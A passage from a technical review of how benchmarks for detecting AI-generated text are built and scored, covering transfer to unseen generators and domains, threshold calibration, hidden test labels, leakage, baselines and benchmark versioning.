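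In RAID (2024), a detector trained on GPT-2's output caught 96.3% of GPT-2 text but only 33.8% of GPT-4 text at a false positive rate of 5%. Dugan and colleagues used the same human texts and the same threshold for both, so false positives can't explain the gap. The gap reflects the four years between the models, but also the fact that GPT-2 is a base model and GPT-4 is a chat model. Binoculars, which isn't trained on any generator's output, caught most text from RAID's closed models but did badly on sampled text from its base models, so a generator's text can be hard to detect for reasons other than its absence from the training data.

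### Separating the generator from the domain

FAIDSet, a corpus released in 2026 with a detector called FAID, has the crossed design. Its training texts are student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families. The unseen generators are Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, and the unseen domain is essays written for the IELTS English test. Detectors must choose between three labels: human, machine and a mixture of the two. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* compares a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa with the published results of FAID and of an older detector, LLM-DetectAIve:

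| Domain | Generators | RoBERTa | FAID | LLM-DetectAIve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (seen) | seen | 93.7% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Academic (seen) | unseen | 92.7% | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| IELTS essays (unseen) | seen | 72.7% | 62.8% | 52.8% |
| IELTS essays (unseen) | unseen | 67.7% | 66.6% | 62.9% |

RoBERTa's score fell by 1 point on new generators in the familiar domain, which is less than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 1.5 points). It fell by 21 points when only the domain was new, and by another 5 points when the generators were new as well.

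New generators can matter, since LLM-DetectAIve lost nearly 19 points on them in the familiar domain. But it scored ten points higher on essays from unseen generators than on essays from seen ones. An unfamiliar generator is unlikely to help a detector, so the two sets of essays probably differ in some other way, such as their mix of labels. That also makes RoBERTa's 5-point loss hard to interpret. IELTS essays are only one new domain, written by English learners, so the 21 points include any effect of the writers' backgrounds.

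A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) built a corpus in which they could change one factor at a time. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: paper abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven models each wrote a counterpart to every text under each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 machine texts. Each prompt specified the length of the human original, and the researchers removed stock phrases, lists and other obvious clues. They fine-tuned a separate classifier for each combination of model, prompt and source.

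The classifiers were almost perfect on test texts made in the same way as their training texts. The researchers then changed one factor:

- **Prompt.** Most changes had little effect. The exception was a prompt that included three human-written examples, where accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%.
- **Model.** Classifiers trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, while transfer between the other models was steadier.
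- **Source.** Classifiers trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

Accuracy understates how much the change of prompt hurt the detection of machine texts. The human texts did not change, so the classifiers presumably still recognised nearly all of them. An accuracy of 80% on equal classes would then mean that they missed about 40% of the machine texts, even though the model and subject matter were familiar. Benchmark builders who hold out generators should therefore consider holding out prompts too. Each classifier was trained on only one model and one prompt, so the losses may be smaller for detectors trained on a more varied corpus.

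Xia and colleagues also tried to explain the losses with 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they measured how much the gap between human and machine texts changed from training to test. For DeBERTa, transfer between models correlated moderately (0.42) with shifts in the share of past-tense verbs. For transfer between sources, no feature remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. A change of domain probably changes too many things at once for any single feature to explain the loss.

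### Transfer between whole benchmarks

Training on one team's benchmark and testing on another's changes the generator, domain, prompts and processing together. A change in performance therefore can't be attributed to any one of them, but this is a good test of whether a detector has learned more than one team's procedure. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* does this with four benchmarks: MAGE, FAIDSet, IntelLabs (peer reviews from five models) and MIRAGE (17 models in five domains). The table gives the share of machine texts that each RoBERTa detector caught at an FPR of 1%. Bold figures are for the benchmark the detector was trained on.

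| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAIDSet | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | **99.9%** | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | **80.1%** | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAIDSet | 83.2% | 3.5% | **92.4%** | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | **78.4%** |
| GPT-2 output (OpenAI's 2019 detector) | 11.3% | 19.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Random scores would catch 1% of machine texts at this threshold, so 3.4% is close to failure. The detector with that score failed on texts other than peer reviews. New generators alone don't explain the failure, because the detector caught nearly all the machine reviews in IntelLabs' benchmark, even though two of the five models that wrote them, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were absent from its training data.

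Detectors trained on more data did not always transfer better to new generators. The MIRAGE detector was trained on 1,000 texts, half of them human texts that GPT-3.5 had polished, and detected 89.1% of IntelLabs' machine-generated reviews. The MAGE detector was trained on hundreds of thousands of texts and detected 52.9%. OpenAI's 2019 detector did best on MAGE among detectors not trained on it, probably because many of MAGE's generators are old.

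Combining benchmarks helped only sometimes. When the researchers trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the best AUROC was 0.997 on IntelLabs but 0.610 on MAGE. On FAIDSet, the combined data gave at most 0.828, compared with 0.920 for a detector trained on MIRAGE alone. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the 0.610 on MAGE is far below the 0.982 of a detector trained on MAGE.

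A detector with a good AUROC can also miss most machine texts at a low FPR. The MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAIDSet but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a low FPR. This happens when some human texts receive the highest scores. The threshold must be set above those scores to keep the FPR low, and most machine texts fall below it.

The researchers found the same problem when they held out each of MAGE's domains in turn. The combined results cover 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts from all ten domains. The detector gave 99.4% of these texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, where a high score indicates machine writing. It gave 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95. Nearly all of its high-confidence errors were human texts scored as machine writing.

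MAGE's surplus of machine texts can explain only a little of this. Correcting for it would lower a score of 0.95 to about 0.88, and the text would still be classified as machine-written. More likely, the detector learned what human writing looks like in nine particular collections and treated anything else as machine-written. M4's detectors made the opposite error, labelling machine text as human, so the direction of the error depends on the data. Labelling human writing as machine-written is the more harmful of the two errors because it leads to false accusations.

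A few labelled texts from the new domain can reduce the loss in performance. The researchers trained a version of the detector to adapt quickly, gave it ten human and ten machine texts from each held-out domain, and combined its scores with those of the original. The average share of machine texts detected at an FPR of 1% rose from 58.8% to 69.0%. This is a useful gain from 20 texts per domain, but the domain is then no longer strictly unseen.

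### Why results on unseen generators conflict

Pudasaini and colleagues tested two detectors on text from models released after the detectors' training data was collected. Both detectors use 30 countable features of language, but one was trained on the PAN competition's texts and the other on COLING's. The table gives the share of machine-generated texts that each detector missed.

| Generator | Texts | PAN detector | COLING detector |
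|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

All three generators were new to both detectors, but each detector performed poorly on a different one. A benchmark with only one held-out generator could therefore have ranked either detector first, depending on which generator was used.

The test contains no human texts, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The COLING detector missed only 3.4% of GPT-5.2's texts, but in a sample of 10,000 texts from its own competition's test set, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). Its low miss rate therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish GPT-5.2's texts from human writing. The PAN detector is more credible, with a false positive rate of 6% on its own test data.

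The COLING detector also relies heavily on the number of paragraphs. In that sample, the machine texts it correctly identified had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the human texts it correctly identified. If Gemini's texts had more paragraphs than GPT-5.2's, that could explain much of the difference between them.

At the other extreme, *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026) reports 98.46% accuracy on text from Claude, a generator left out of the detector's training data. The detector caught every Claude text and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the human ones. Rehman and Islam conclude that it learned general features of machine writing, but the way they built the dataset suggests a less impressive explanation.

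All the machine texts in that dataset are paraphrases of articles from one web corpus, and all three generators (GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Claude) received the same instruction to rephrase the text paragraph by paragraph. The human articles had gone through a cleaning step that, among other things, replaced typographic characters with plain ones. Rehman and Islam left the LLaMA and Claude texts almost raw. A detector trained on raw LLaMA text and cleaned human text could learn to look for curly quotation marks or stock opening phrases, and then find them in Claude's text too. (Line breaks are an unlikely cue here, because DeBERTa's tokenizer drops them.)

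The detector may also have trained on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA paraphrases of the same articles that Claude paraphrased, since Rehman and Islam describe a random split rather than one grouped by article. Accuracy on the unseen generator was higher than the 97.53% on the ordinary test, which is suspicious. Rerunning the experiment after cleaning both classes with the same program would show how much of the result remains.

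In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found both outcomes in the same experiment. They trained five classifiers on HC3's human and ChatGPT answers, after matching the lengths of the two classes, and tested them on answers from five open models, with 200 answers per model for each of two question sets. On HC3's questions, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for every unseen model. On questions from ELI5, a separate collection from the Reddit forum of that name, DeBERTa's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.607, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

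Differences in how the two teams collected and formatted the answers are a more plausible cause of the collapse than the change of domain, which is Baidya and colleagues' explanation. About 69% of their HC3 pairs also come from the ELI5 forum, so the subject matter can't have changed very much. DeBERTa gave human answers in the new collection an average machine-writing score of 0.85, so it failed by calling nearly everything machine-written. ELECTRA, another classifier trained on the same HC3 texts, kept an AUROC of at least 0.910 on ELI5, so the failure also depends on the detector.

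In these experiments, detectors lose little performance when the generator changes but the type of prompt, the domain and the source of human texts stay the same. They lose much more when the human texts or their processing also change. Detectors with small losses may rely on features that stayed constant, so their results do not show that they recognise machine writing in general. Normalising the formatting of both classes before a held-out test removes one such feature.

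It is also difficult to predict which generators will be hard for detectors. Baidya and colleagues used a language model's internal representations to measure the distance between each model's texts and those of ChatGPT, the training generator. They found a weak tendency for closer texts to cause larger losses. Qwen 2.5's texts were the closest to ChatGPT's and caused the largest losses for most of the detectors. With only five generators, this is only a reason to doubt the assumption that models least like the training generator cause the most trouble.

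### New versions of the same model

Companies update the models behind their services, so a model's output can change while its name stays the same. To examine this, M4 (Wang et al.) compares output from March and September 2023. Such a comparison can isolate the effect of an update if the prompts and human texts stay fixed. However, six months is a short interval, and a benchmark needs output from many versions of a model to show a trend.

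*EvoBench* (2025) covers 29 versions of language models from seven families. Some are successive releases, and others are models that developers altered by fine-tuning or by pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. All 14 detection methods it tested struggled to maintain their performance across versions. One remedy it proposes for zero-shot detectors is to prune the language model that calculates the probabilities, so that the detector depends more on features the versions share.

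A detector can do worse on a new release of a model than on a different size of the same release. Baidya and colleagues trained simple classifiers on numerical summaries of each text's meaning. One trained on Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model's text but 0.818 on text from Llama 3.1 8B. Another, trained on Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.941 on text from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These are only two pairs, but they are consistent with OpenTuringBench's finding that most detectors did well on larger models from a family seen in training. Training on one size of a model and testing on another is therefore a weak test of how well a detector will work on the next release.

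*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (September 2026) includes older and newer models from four families, all answering the same 1,000 prompts. Averaging the published F1 scores of its 15 detectors gives:

| Family | Older model | F1 | Newer model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 70.2% | V4-Pro | 66.9% |
| GLM | GLM-4 32B | 69.7% | GLM-5.1 | 71.1% |
| GPT | GPT-4o | 71.5% | GPT-5.5 | 67.7% |
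| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B | 73.1% | Qwen3.6-Max | 68.8% |

Three families became three to four points harder to detect, and GLM became slightly easier. The human texts are the same, so these changes come entirely from the machine texts. The changes are fairly small, but a classifier fitted to patterns in an older version's text could lose many more points.

### Language models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can act as a detector if it is asked who wrote a text. Until recently this worked badly. Baidya and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.847 on HC3 and 0.909 on ELI5 from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.999 on both sets from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made GPT-4o-mini perform worse.

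Newer models are much better. The sharp rise in F1 across the three generations of detectors in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* came with a change in the kind of errors they made, although every model used the same prompt, with no examples:

| Release date of detectors | Human texts wrongly flagged | Texts from 2026 models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 48.1% |
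| 2026 | 3.6% | 13.4% |

The oldest models classified almost all text as human-written, and the middle group often misclassified human text as machine-generated. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a mean F1 of 99.2%. Models were not consistently better at detecting their own text. Four of the 15 detectors did significantly better on their own output than on that of other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse.

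By late 2026 the best language models had caught up with a leading trained detector. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* compares them with Pangram 4.1 on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one, a difference too small to rank them. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the wording rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

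Most of those benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen the test texts in training. To check, the researchers tested the models on 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the models were using dates as evidence. Each of the three leading models tested this way changed at most four verdicts about the wording, no more than when the researchers reran the original prompt.

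Another test used 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The models' labels matched Pangram's on 93–98% of them. This is weaker evidence, because nobody had verified who wrote the articles, and two detectors can make the same mistake. One of the researchers also works for Pangram. Still, the results on the stories and the news articles make it unlikely that memorised benchmark texts explain most of the models' performance.

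Language models prompted to act as detectors don't fit benchmarks built around a training split. Holding out a generator only works if the benchmark's builder controls the detector's training data, and a prompted language model has already learned from a huge and mostly undisclosed collection of text. That collection may include output from the "unseen" generator and even the benchmark itself. The only reliable way to hold out test data is by date, using human and machine texts that both appeared after the detector's release.

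Fixed training splits are still useful for comparing fine-tuned classifiers, because they ensure that any difference in performance comes from the method rather than better data. But a benchmark that admits only detectors trained on its own split would now exclude some of the best ones. It makes sense to put detectors trained on other data in a separate category and to require their release dates and full prompts.

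Such detectors can also label a text human because they recognise its author, even if they cannot recognise machine writing. The same study found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, apparently by drawing on the writers' other work. A benchmark full of well-known writers could therefore understate how often these detectors would label an unpublished writer's text as machine-generated. Benchmark builders could test this by reporting the FPR separately for writers with and without a large body of work online.

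## Publishing fixed splits, scoring rules and hidden labels

"Reproducible" can mean that rerunning the same code on the same split gives the same number, that two detectors tested under the same rules have comparable scores, or that a team with newly collected texts would reach the same conclusion. A standard split mainly helps with comparing detectors. An exact rerun requires much more than the split, and no fixed split can show whether a conclusion holds on new texts.

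A detector's results can be hard to reproduce exactly. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, built a benchmark for Kazakh and trained several versions of the classifier mDeBERTa on it. One version caught between 32.4% and 99.7% of machine texts across training runs that differed only in their random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the training texts. Ozaman therefore averaged three runs, but retraining the final detector with the same recipe and seeds still moved its detection rate from 85.2% to 88.8%.

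Results from commercial detectors are harder to reproduce, because the vendor can change the model at any time. Dugan and colleagues queried GPTZero for RAID on 24 January 2024, and outsiders may never be able to run that version. Publishing the detector's score for every text solves much of the problem, since anyone can then recompute the metrics.

Comparisons on a shared split can also fail if the protocol is incomplete. The Binoculars formula needs two language models, and on the Kazakh data its AUROC was 0.931 with Gemma 4 models and 0.509 with Qwen3 models. Two teams could therefore run Binoculars correctly on the same test texts and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

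New texts are the hardest test for detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark human texts and found higher rates on web pages. Some of the excess may come from machine-generated pages that the researchers counted as human. But the result is consistent with the large drops in performance when detectors are tested on a different benchmark.

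### What to fix and publish

| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Split files | An identifier, a part (training, development or test) and a checksum for every text | Users may have a different version of the files |
| Preprocessing | The program itself, and which texts it ran on | Converting Latin-alphabet Kazakh to Cyrillic raised one detector's catch rate from 0% to 99% without retraining |
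| Truncation | The maximum number of tokens, and the tokenizer that counts them | A limit of 512 tokens discards most of a long article |
| Models | The exact version of every generator, classifier and scoring model | Binoculars went from good to useless with a change of scoring models |
| Random seeds | Seeds for the split and for training, with results from several runs | One seed may catch three times as many texts as another |
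| Threshold | Its value, and the identifiers of the texts used to set it | The FPR may be a setting rather than a finding |
| Metric | The scoring code, including which direction of the score means "machine" | An AUROC of 0.03 becomes 0.97 if someone reverses the score |
| Breakdown | Text counts and both error rates by generator, domain and length | An average can hide a group for which the detector fails |

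A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If one character changes, the code almost certainly changes, so two teams can confirm they have the same text without sending it to each other. This is especially useful when copyright prevents republication. For news, web and educational pages, Ozaman publishes identifiers and a program that rebuilds the passages from public sources. If a rebuilt passage has the wrong checksum, the user knows before testing any detector that the text differs from the original.

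A benchmark's scoring rules should state whether a higher score means human or machine, because the direction that works can change with the generator. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, found that a plain likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.028 on texts from GPT-OSS-20B and 0.783 on texts from GPT-OSS-120B. On the smaller model's output, the usual rule that predictable text is machine-written ranked human and machine texts in almost exactly the wrong order. They had fixed the direction before testing and did not change it. Anyone who reversed it for GPT-OSS-20B alone could have reported 0.972, but a user who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't tell which direction to use.

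### Where the threshold comes from

Detectors score text on different scales, so comparing them all at a threshold of 0.5 is almost meaningless. At that threshold, a RAID table reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025) gives false positive rates of 99.3% for GLTR, 23.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 3.5% for RADAR and 0.0% for Binoculars.

Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold on RAID's own human texts so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. This allows a fair comparison of true positive rates, but it also fixes every false positive rate at 5%. If a detector with a threshold chosen elsewhere would flag 12% of RAID's human texts, the results would still show 5%.

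The RAID competition set a separate threshold for each domain. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, each threshold started at the detector's average score on human-written text and moved in shrinking steps until the false positive rate (FPR) was within 0.05 percentage points of 5%. A detector that would wrongly flag a far larger share of human-written poems than news articles at any single threshold therefore shows an FPR of about 5% for both.

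Tang and colleagues measured errors that this kind of procedure can hide. Their detector adds up how much the earlier context raises each token's probability, compared with the expected rise under a language model. They tried three ways of scaling the total, set each threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 2,000 human-written texts from the development split of the GEN corpus, and then kept it fixed. The table gives the FPR on three test sets.

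| Scaling | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the number of tokens | 3.85% | 11.87% | 5.85% |
| Divided by the square root of that number | 3.70% | 6.53% | 3.25% |
| Divided by the expected standard deviation | 3.75% | 6.95% | 3.50% |

Setting the thresholds separately on each test set would have put every figure in the table at about 5% and hidden the main drawback of dividing by the number of tokens. With frozen thresholds, the version that divides by token count caught the most machine-generated texts on all three test sets, but it also wrongly flagged the most human texts, more than twice the intended number on DetectRL-X.

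A similar drift can affect the comparison between two detectors. In a separate check in *NormDetect*, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human texts, 2.8 times the rate the researchers had calibrated it to. When they loosened NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21 human texts, the two detectors caught almost the same share of machine texts, 61.2% and 60.3%. The researchers present this comparison only as a diagnostic because they used evaluation data to choose the looser threshold.

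The simplest remedy is to set the threshold on human texts excluded from the test. *Attacking Only Half the Data* divides 1,440 human texts from RAID into halves. The threshold τ is the score that 99% of the texts in the calibration half fall below, and the false positive rate is the share of texts in the other half that score above τ. With τ at −0.869, Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human texts (0.8%) and caught 531 of 720 machine texts (74%). Both halves come from the same eight domains, so the check accounts for chance differences between samples but not for texts from other sources.

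Ozaman used a stricter version, setting the threshold on 391 human passages from topics that appeared in neither the training texts nor the test. This lowered the share of human test passages that mDeBERTa flagged from 7.6% at its default threshold to 0.8%, and it still caught 98.8% of machine texts from familiar generators. But with 391 passages, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1% depends on about four of them, and its true FPR could be between 0.4% and 2.6%. Treating the threshold as known would make the confidence interval around the 0.8% too narrow, so Ozaman chose the threshold again in every statistical resample, which gave a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.7%.

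Larger calibration sets reduce this problem. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses 80,000 human documents, 10,000 in each of eight formats, and sets a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected. It still reports the observed false positive rate in every evaluation, because even 80,000 documents can't guarantee the rate on a different kind of text.

A builder can correct for differences in text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200-token texts and applied them to 10-token texts. Binoculars flagged 29% of the short human texts and a likelihood detector flagged 1%. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average FPR back to 5.0%. This protects writers of short texts, but it can lower the detection rate. With thresholds for each length, one version of the Kazakh classifier caught 98.7% of full passages and 67.3% of 50-word excerpts.

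A benchmark should probably report TPR at a matched FPR, which is best for comparing detectors, and also TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed in advance, which show how a detector would perform for a user.

### How RAID and COLING hide their labels

If the test labels are public, developers can choose the version of a detector that scores best on the test set, even if they never train on it. Ozaman reports a mild form of this, having compared several combinations of detectors on the test set before choosing one to release. The chosen combination flagged 0.9% of human test passages and 1.5% of the development passages. Uncertainty could explain the gap, but Ozaman sensibly treats the development figure as less biased.

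RAID reduces the temptation by releasing 10% of its data without labels. A developer runs a detector on those texts and uploads the scores, along with a file describing the detector. According to *raid bench*, the PyPI page for RAID's software, a program then calculates the results and a maintainer adds them to the public leaderboard. The leaderboard has separate sections for detectors trained on RAID and those that were not, so a classifier that has learned RAID's domains and generators does not appear next to one that has never seen them.

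The 2025 COLING competition released its data in stages. Wang and colleagues describe the schedule for Task 1:

| Date | Texts available | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August to 29 October 2024 | Training, development, dev-test | Training, development |
| 30 October to 4 November 2024 | All of these and the final test | Training, development, dev-test |
| After 4 November 2024 | All | All |

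Entrants were allowed to train only on the organisers' data and to make only a limited number of submissions during the six-day final. The results of the organisers' RoBERTa classifier show why separate test sources matter. Its accuracy was 96.2% on the development set, which was a random part of the same merged corpus as the training data, but 83.1% on the dev-test set and 74.9% on the final test.

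Each design has a drawback. RAID lets researchers compare a detector from 2026 with one from 2024 on the same hidden texts, but every submission reveals a little about those texts. COLING's final test was harder to exploit while it was running. Once the organisers had published the labels, researchers could study the errors in detail but could no longer use it as a hidden test.

### How hidden tests still leak

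Repeated submissions let developers select lucky results. If someone submits 20 equally good versions of a detector, and chance moves each score independently by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will on average be about 0.9 points too high. Real versions of one detector make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it could still change a close ranking. The top three teams in COLING's English task were within 0.27 macro-F1 points of each other. RAID's instructions allow several detectors in one submission, which makes honest comparisons convenient but also makes this kind of selection easier.

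Limiting submissions helps keep detectors from adapting to the hidden test set, as does requiring developers to name one official version before they see any results. A benchmark can also keep a second hidden set and use it only occasionally. If a detector does much better on the set its developer has submitted to many times, it has probably adapted to that set.

Self-reported training data is difficult to check. RAID relies on developers to say whether they trained on it, and COLING could forbid outside data but not inspect every entrant's computer. Developers may also be wrong, because they don't always know what the language model inside their detector was trained on. Results can provide some evidence, since Dugan and colleagues found that detectors do best on domains and generators like those in their training data. They suggest that such patterns may reveal what closed detectors such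 as GPTZero were trained on. But a detector may also do well on some texts for other reasons, so these patterns justify only further questions.

Anyone can discover some of RAID's hidden labels by finding test texts in the public datasets that supplied its human-written texts, since a match shows that a person wrote the text. The human-written reviews come from a well-known IMDb collection, for example, and the recipes and poems come from other public datasets. The competition's organisers gave entrants links to these sources so that they could collect more human training texts.

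*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* acknowledges the risk but considers it small, because the sources are mostly large and the TPR is calculated only on machine texts, which have never been public. The size of the sources is reassuring for most domains, but less so for news, where RAID took 1,980 of the 2,225 articles in a BBC collection. Keeping the machine texts secret also gives less protection than it seems to. Each domain's threshold is set using so few human texts that a detector that has memorised them as human will get a lower threshold and catch more machine texts. Commissioning new human texts would avoid this but cost much more.

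### Why ordinary baselines belong in the protocol

A new detector can look strong because it is compared with weak baselines. Several recent papers compared a specialised detector with OpenAI's 2019 classifier, which was trained only to detect GPT-2 output, without retraining it on the benchmark. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* instead uses a baseline RoBERTa model, fine-tuned in the standard way on each benchmark's training data.

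| Test | Metric | Published detector | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs, reviews by GPT-4o | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor, 63.5% | 100.0% |
| IntelLabs, reviews by Gemini 1.5 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor, 59.7% | 99.99% |
| FAIDSet, familiar domains | Three-way accuracy | FAID, 95.6% | 93.7% |
| MAGE, standard test | AUROC | Longformer, 0.990 | 0.982 |
| MAGE, paraphrased test | AUROC | Longformer, 0.750 | 0.782 |

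On a fourth benchmark, MIRAGE, the smaller RoBERTa tied with the specialised detector on AUROC and was slightly behind on the other three metrics, while a larger RoBERTa was ahead on all four. Overall, the plain classifier clearly won on peer reviews and roughly tied elsewhere. The MAGE results also give less reason to use long inputs, because the Longformer took up to 4,096 tokens and RoBERTa only 512.

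Anchor and RoBERTa had access to the same labelled reviews, but the comparison is uneven because Anchor used them only to set its threshold, while RoBERTa was trained on them. A method that needs few labels may still be useful where nobody has training data. The result does show that peer reviews in this benchmark do not require a specialised detector.

A score of 100% is also a reason to examine the benchmark. RoBERTa can exploit line breaks and other artifacts, and the version trained on IntelLabs' reviews did badly on other kinds of text. A protocol should therefore include a baseline that uses only surface features. On the Kazakh benchmark, Ozaman trained a logistic regression on 23 features such as punctuation, digits and variation in sentence length. It detected 78.8% of machine texts from familiar generators at a false positive rate of 2.2%, while the best zero-shot detector caught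 50.3% at 0.8%. The false positive rates differ, so the results don't strictly rank the two methods, but the surface features clearly provide a lot of information about the class.

Organisers can run and publish such baselines before a competition. In COLING's English task, 14 of 36 teams beat the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa. Without that baseline, many of the other entries would have looked like reasonable new methods.

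### Frozen benchmarks and numbered versions

Freezing a benchmark keeps its scores comparable. If the texts never change, a rise from 80% to 90% must come from the detector or from how its developer used the test. But the generators become outdated, and developers gradually adapt to the benchmark. Dugan and colleagues expect developers to adapt to RAID even if nobody trains on its test texts, and plan to release new versions occasionally. Scores on a fixed benchmark can also get so high that they leave little room to measure further progress, as the near-perfect top scores in the RAID competition do.

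Renewing the benchmark keeps its generators current, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A detector that catches 85% of texts in the new version may be better than one that caught 90% in the old version. Finding out requires running both detectors on the same texts, which is impossible if a vendor has withdrawn one of them. Vendors also withdraw generators. OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 version that RAID used, so RAID can't add a new domain without also changing its mix of generators.

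Numbered versions are the best compromise. The builder keeps version 1 available and unchanged, and publishes new texts as version 2. Every reported score includes the version number. To compare the versions, the builder runs several open detectors on both and publishes all the results. If every detector scores lower on version 2, that suggests version 2 is harder. But the drop is not a reliable way to convert old scores into new ones, because a generator that is hard for one detector may be easy for another.

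A corrected benchmark also needs a new version number. For example, repairing the mislabelled files prepared from DetectRL would change the false positive rates measured on them, so scores from before and after the repair should not appear in the same table. If the leaderboard has kept every detector's score for every text, the builder can recalculate the old results with the correct labels without rerunning the detectors, though any detectors trained on the faulty files would still need retraining.

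It is better to document some errors than to remove them silently. After freezing the Kazakh benchmark, Ozaman checked 52 of its human-written passages and found only 33 valid. Others were incomplete or read like machine translation. Ozaman left the files unchanged and published the judgements with them, so that users can see how the defects affect their results and a later version can omit the defective passages.

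### MGTEVAL as a shared pipeline

Software can enforce many of these rules. *MGTEVAL*, released in April 2026, has four parts that build a dataset, alter its machine texts to test robustness, train detectors and evaluate them. It includes 26 detectors and works through a web page or the command line. All four parts use the same record format, and each run saves its settings and output files.

The platform treats zero-shot detectors much like trained ones. It takes a detector's raw score s and fits

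p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs + β)))

on labelled training texts, where α and β are chosen so that p best matches the labels. This puts scores with very different scales on a common scale from 0 to 1. The platform fixes each threshold at this stage and keeps it for both the ordinary and the altered test texts. In the published test, this exposed a failure that AUROC alone would have missed. The detector NPR had an AUROC of 0.80, but its accuracy was 50.0% and its F1 66.7%, exactly the scores it would get by labelling every text "machine".

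The same test shows that a common pipeline doesn't guarantee reliable measurements. The researchers used 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and kept a tenth of them for testing. About 100 human texts are far too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%, since a single false positive gives an FPR of about 1%. At that sample size, the column for 0.1% gives the TPR with no false positives. The detector TOCSIN caught 79% of machine texts at an FPR of 1% and none at 0.1%, a difference caused by a single human text.

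Some results also appear to come from errors in the pipeline. RADAR had an AUROC of 0.157, far below chance, although it did reasonably well on RAID. An entropy-based detector had an AUROC of 0.180 but an accuracy of 72.5%. The program probably reversed the direction of both detectors' scores when calculating AUROC. If so, everyone who uses the same version will get the same wrong numbers, although sharing the pipeline also makes such mistakes easier to find and correct. Developers of new detectors should therefore first check that the pipeline can reproduce a few results from other software.
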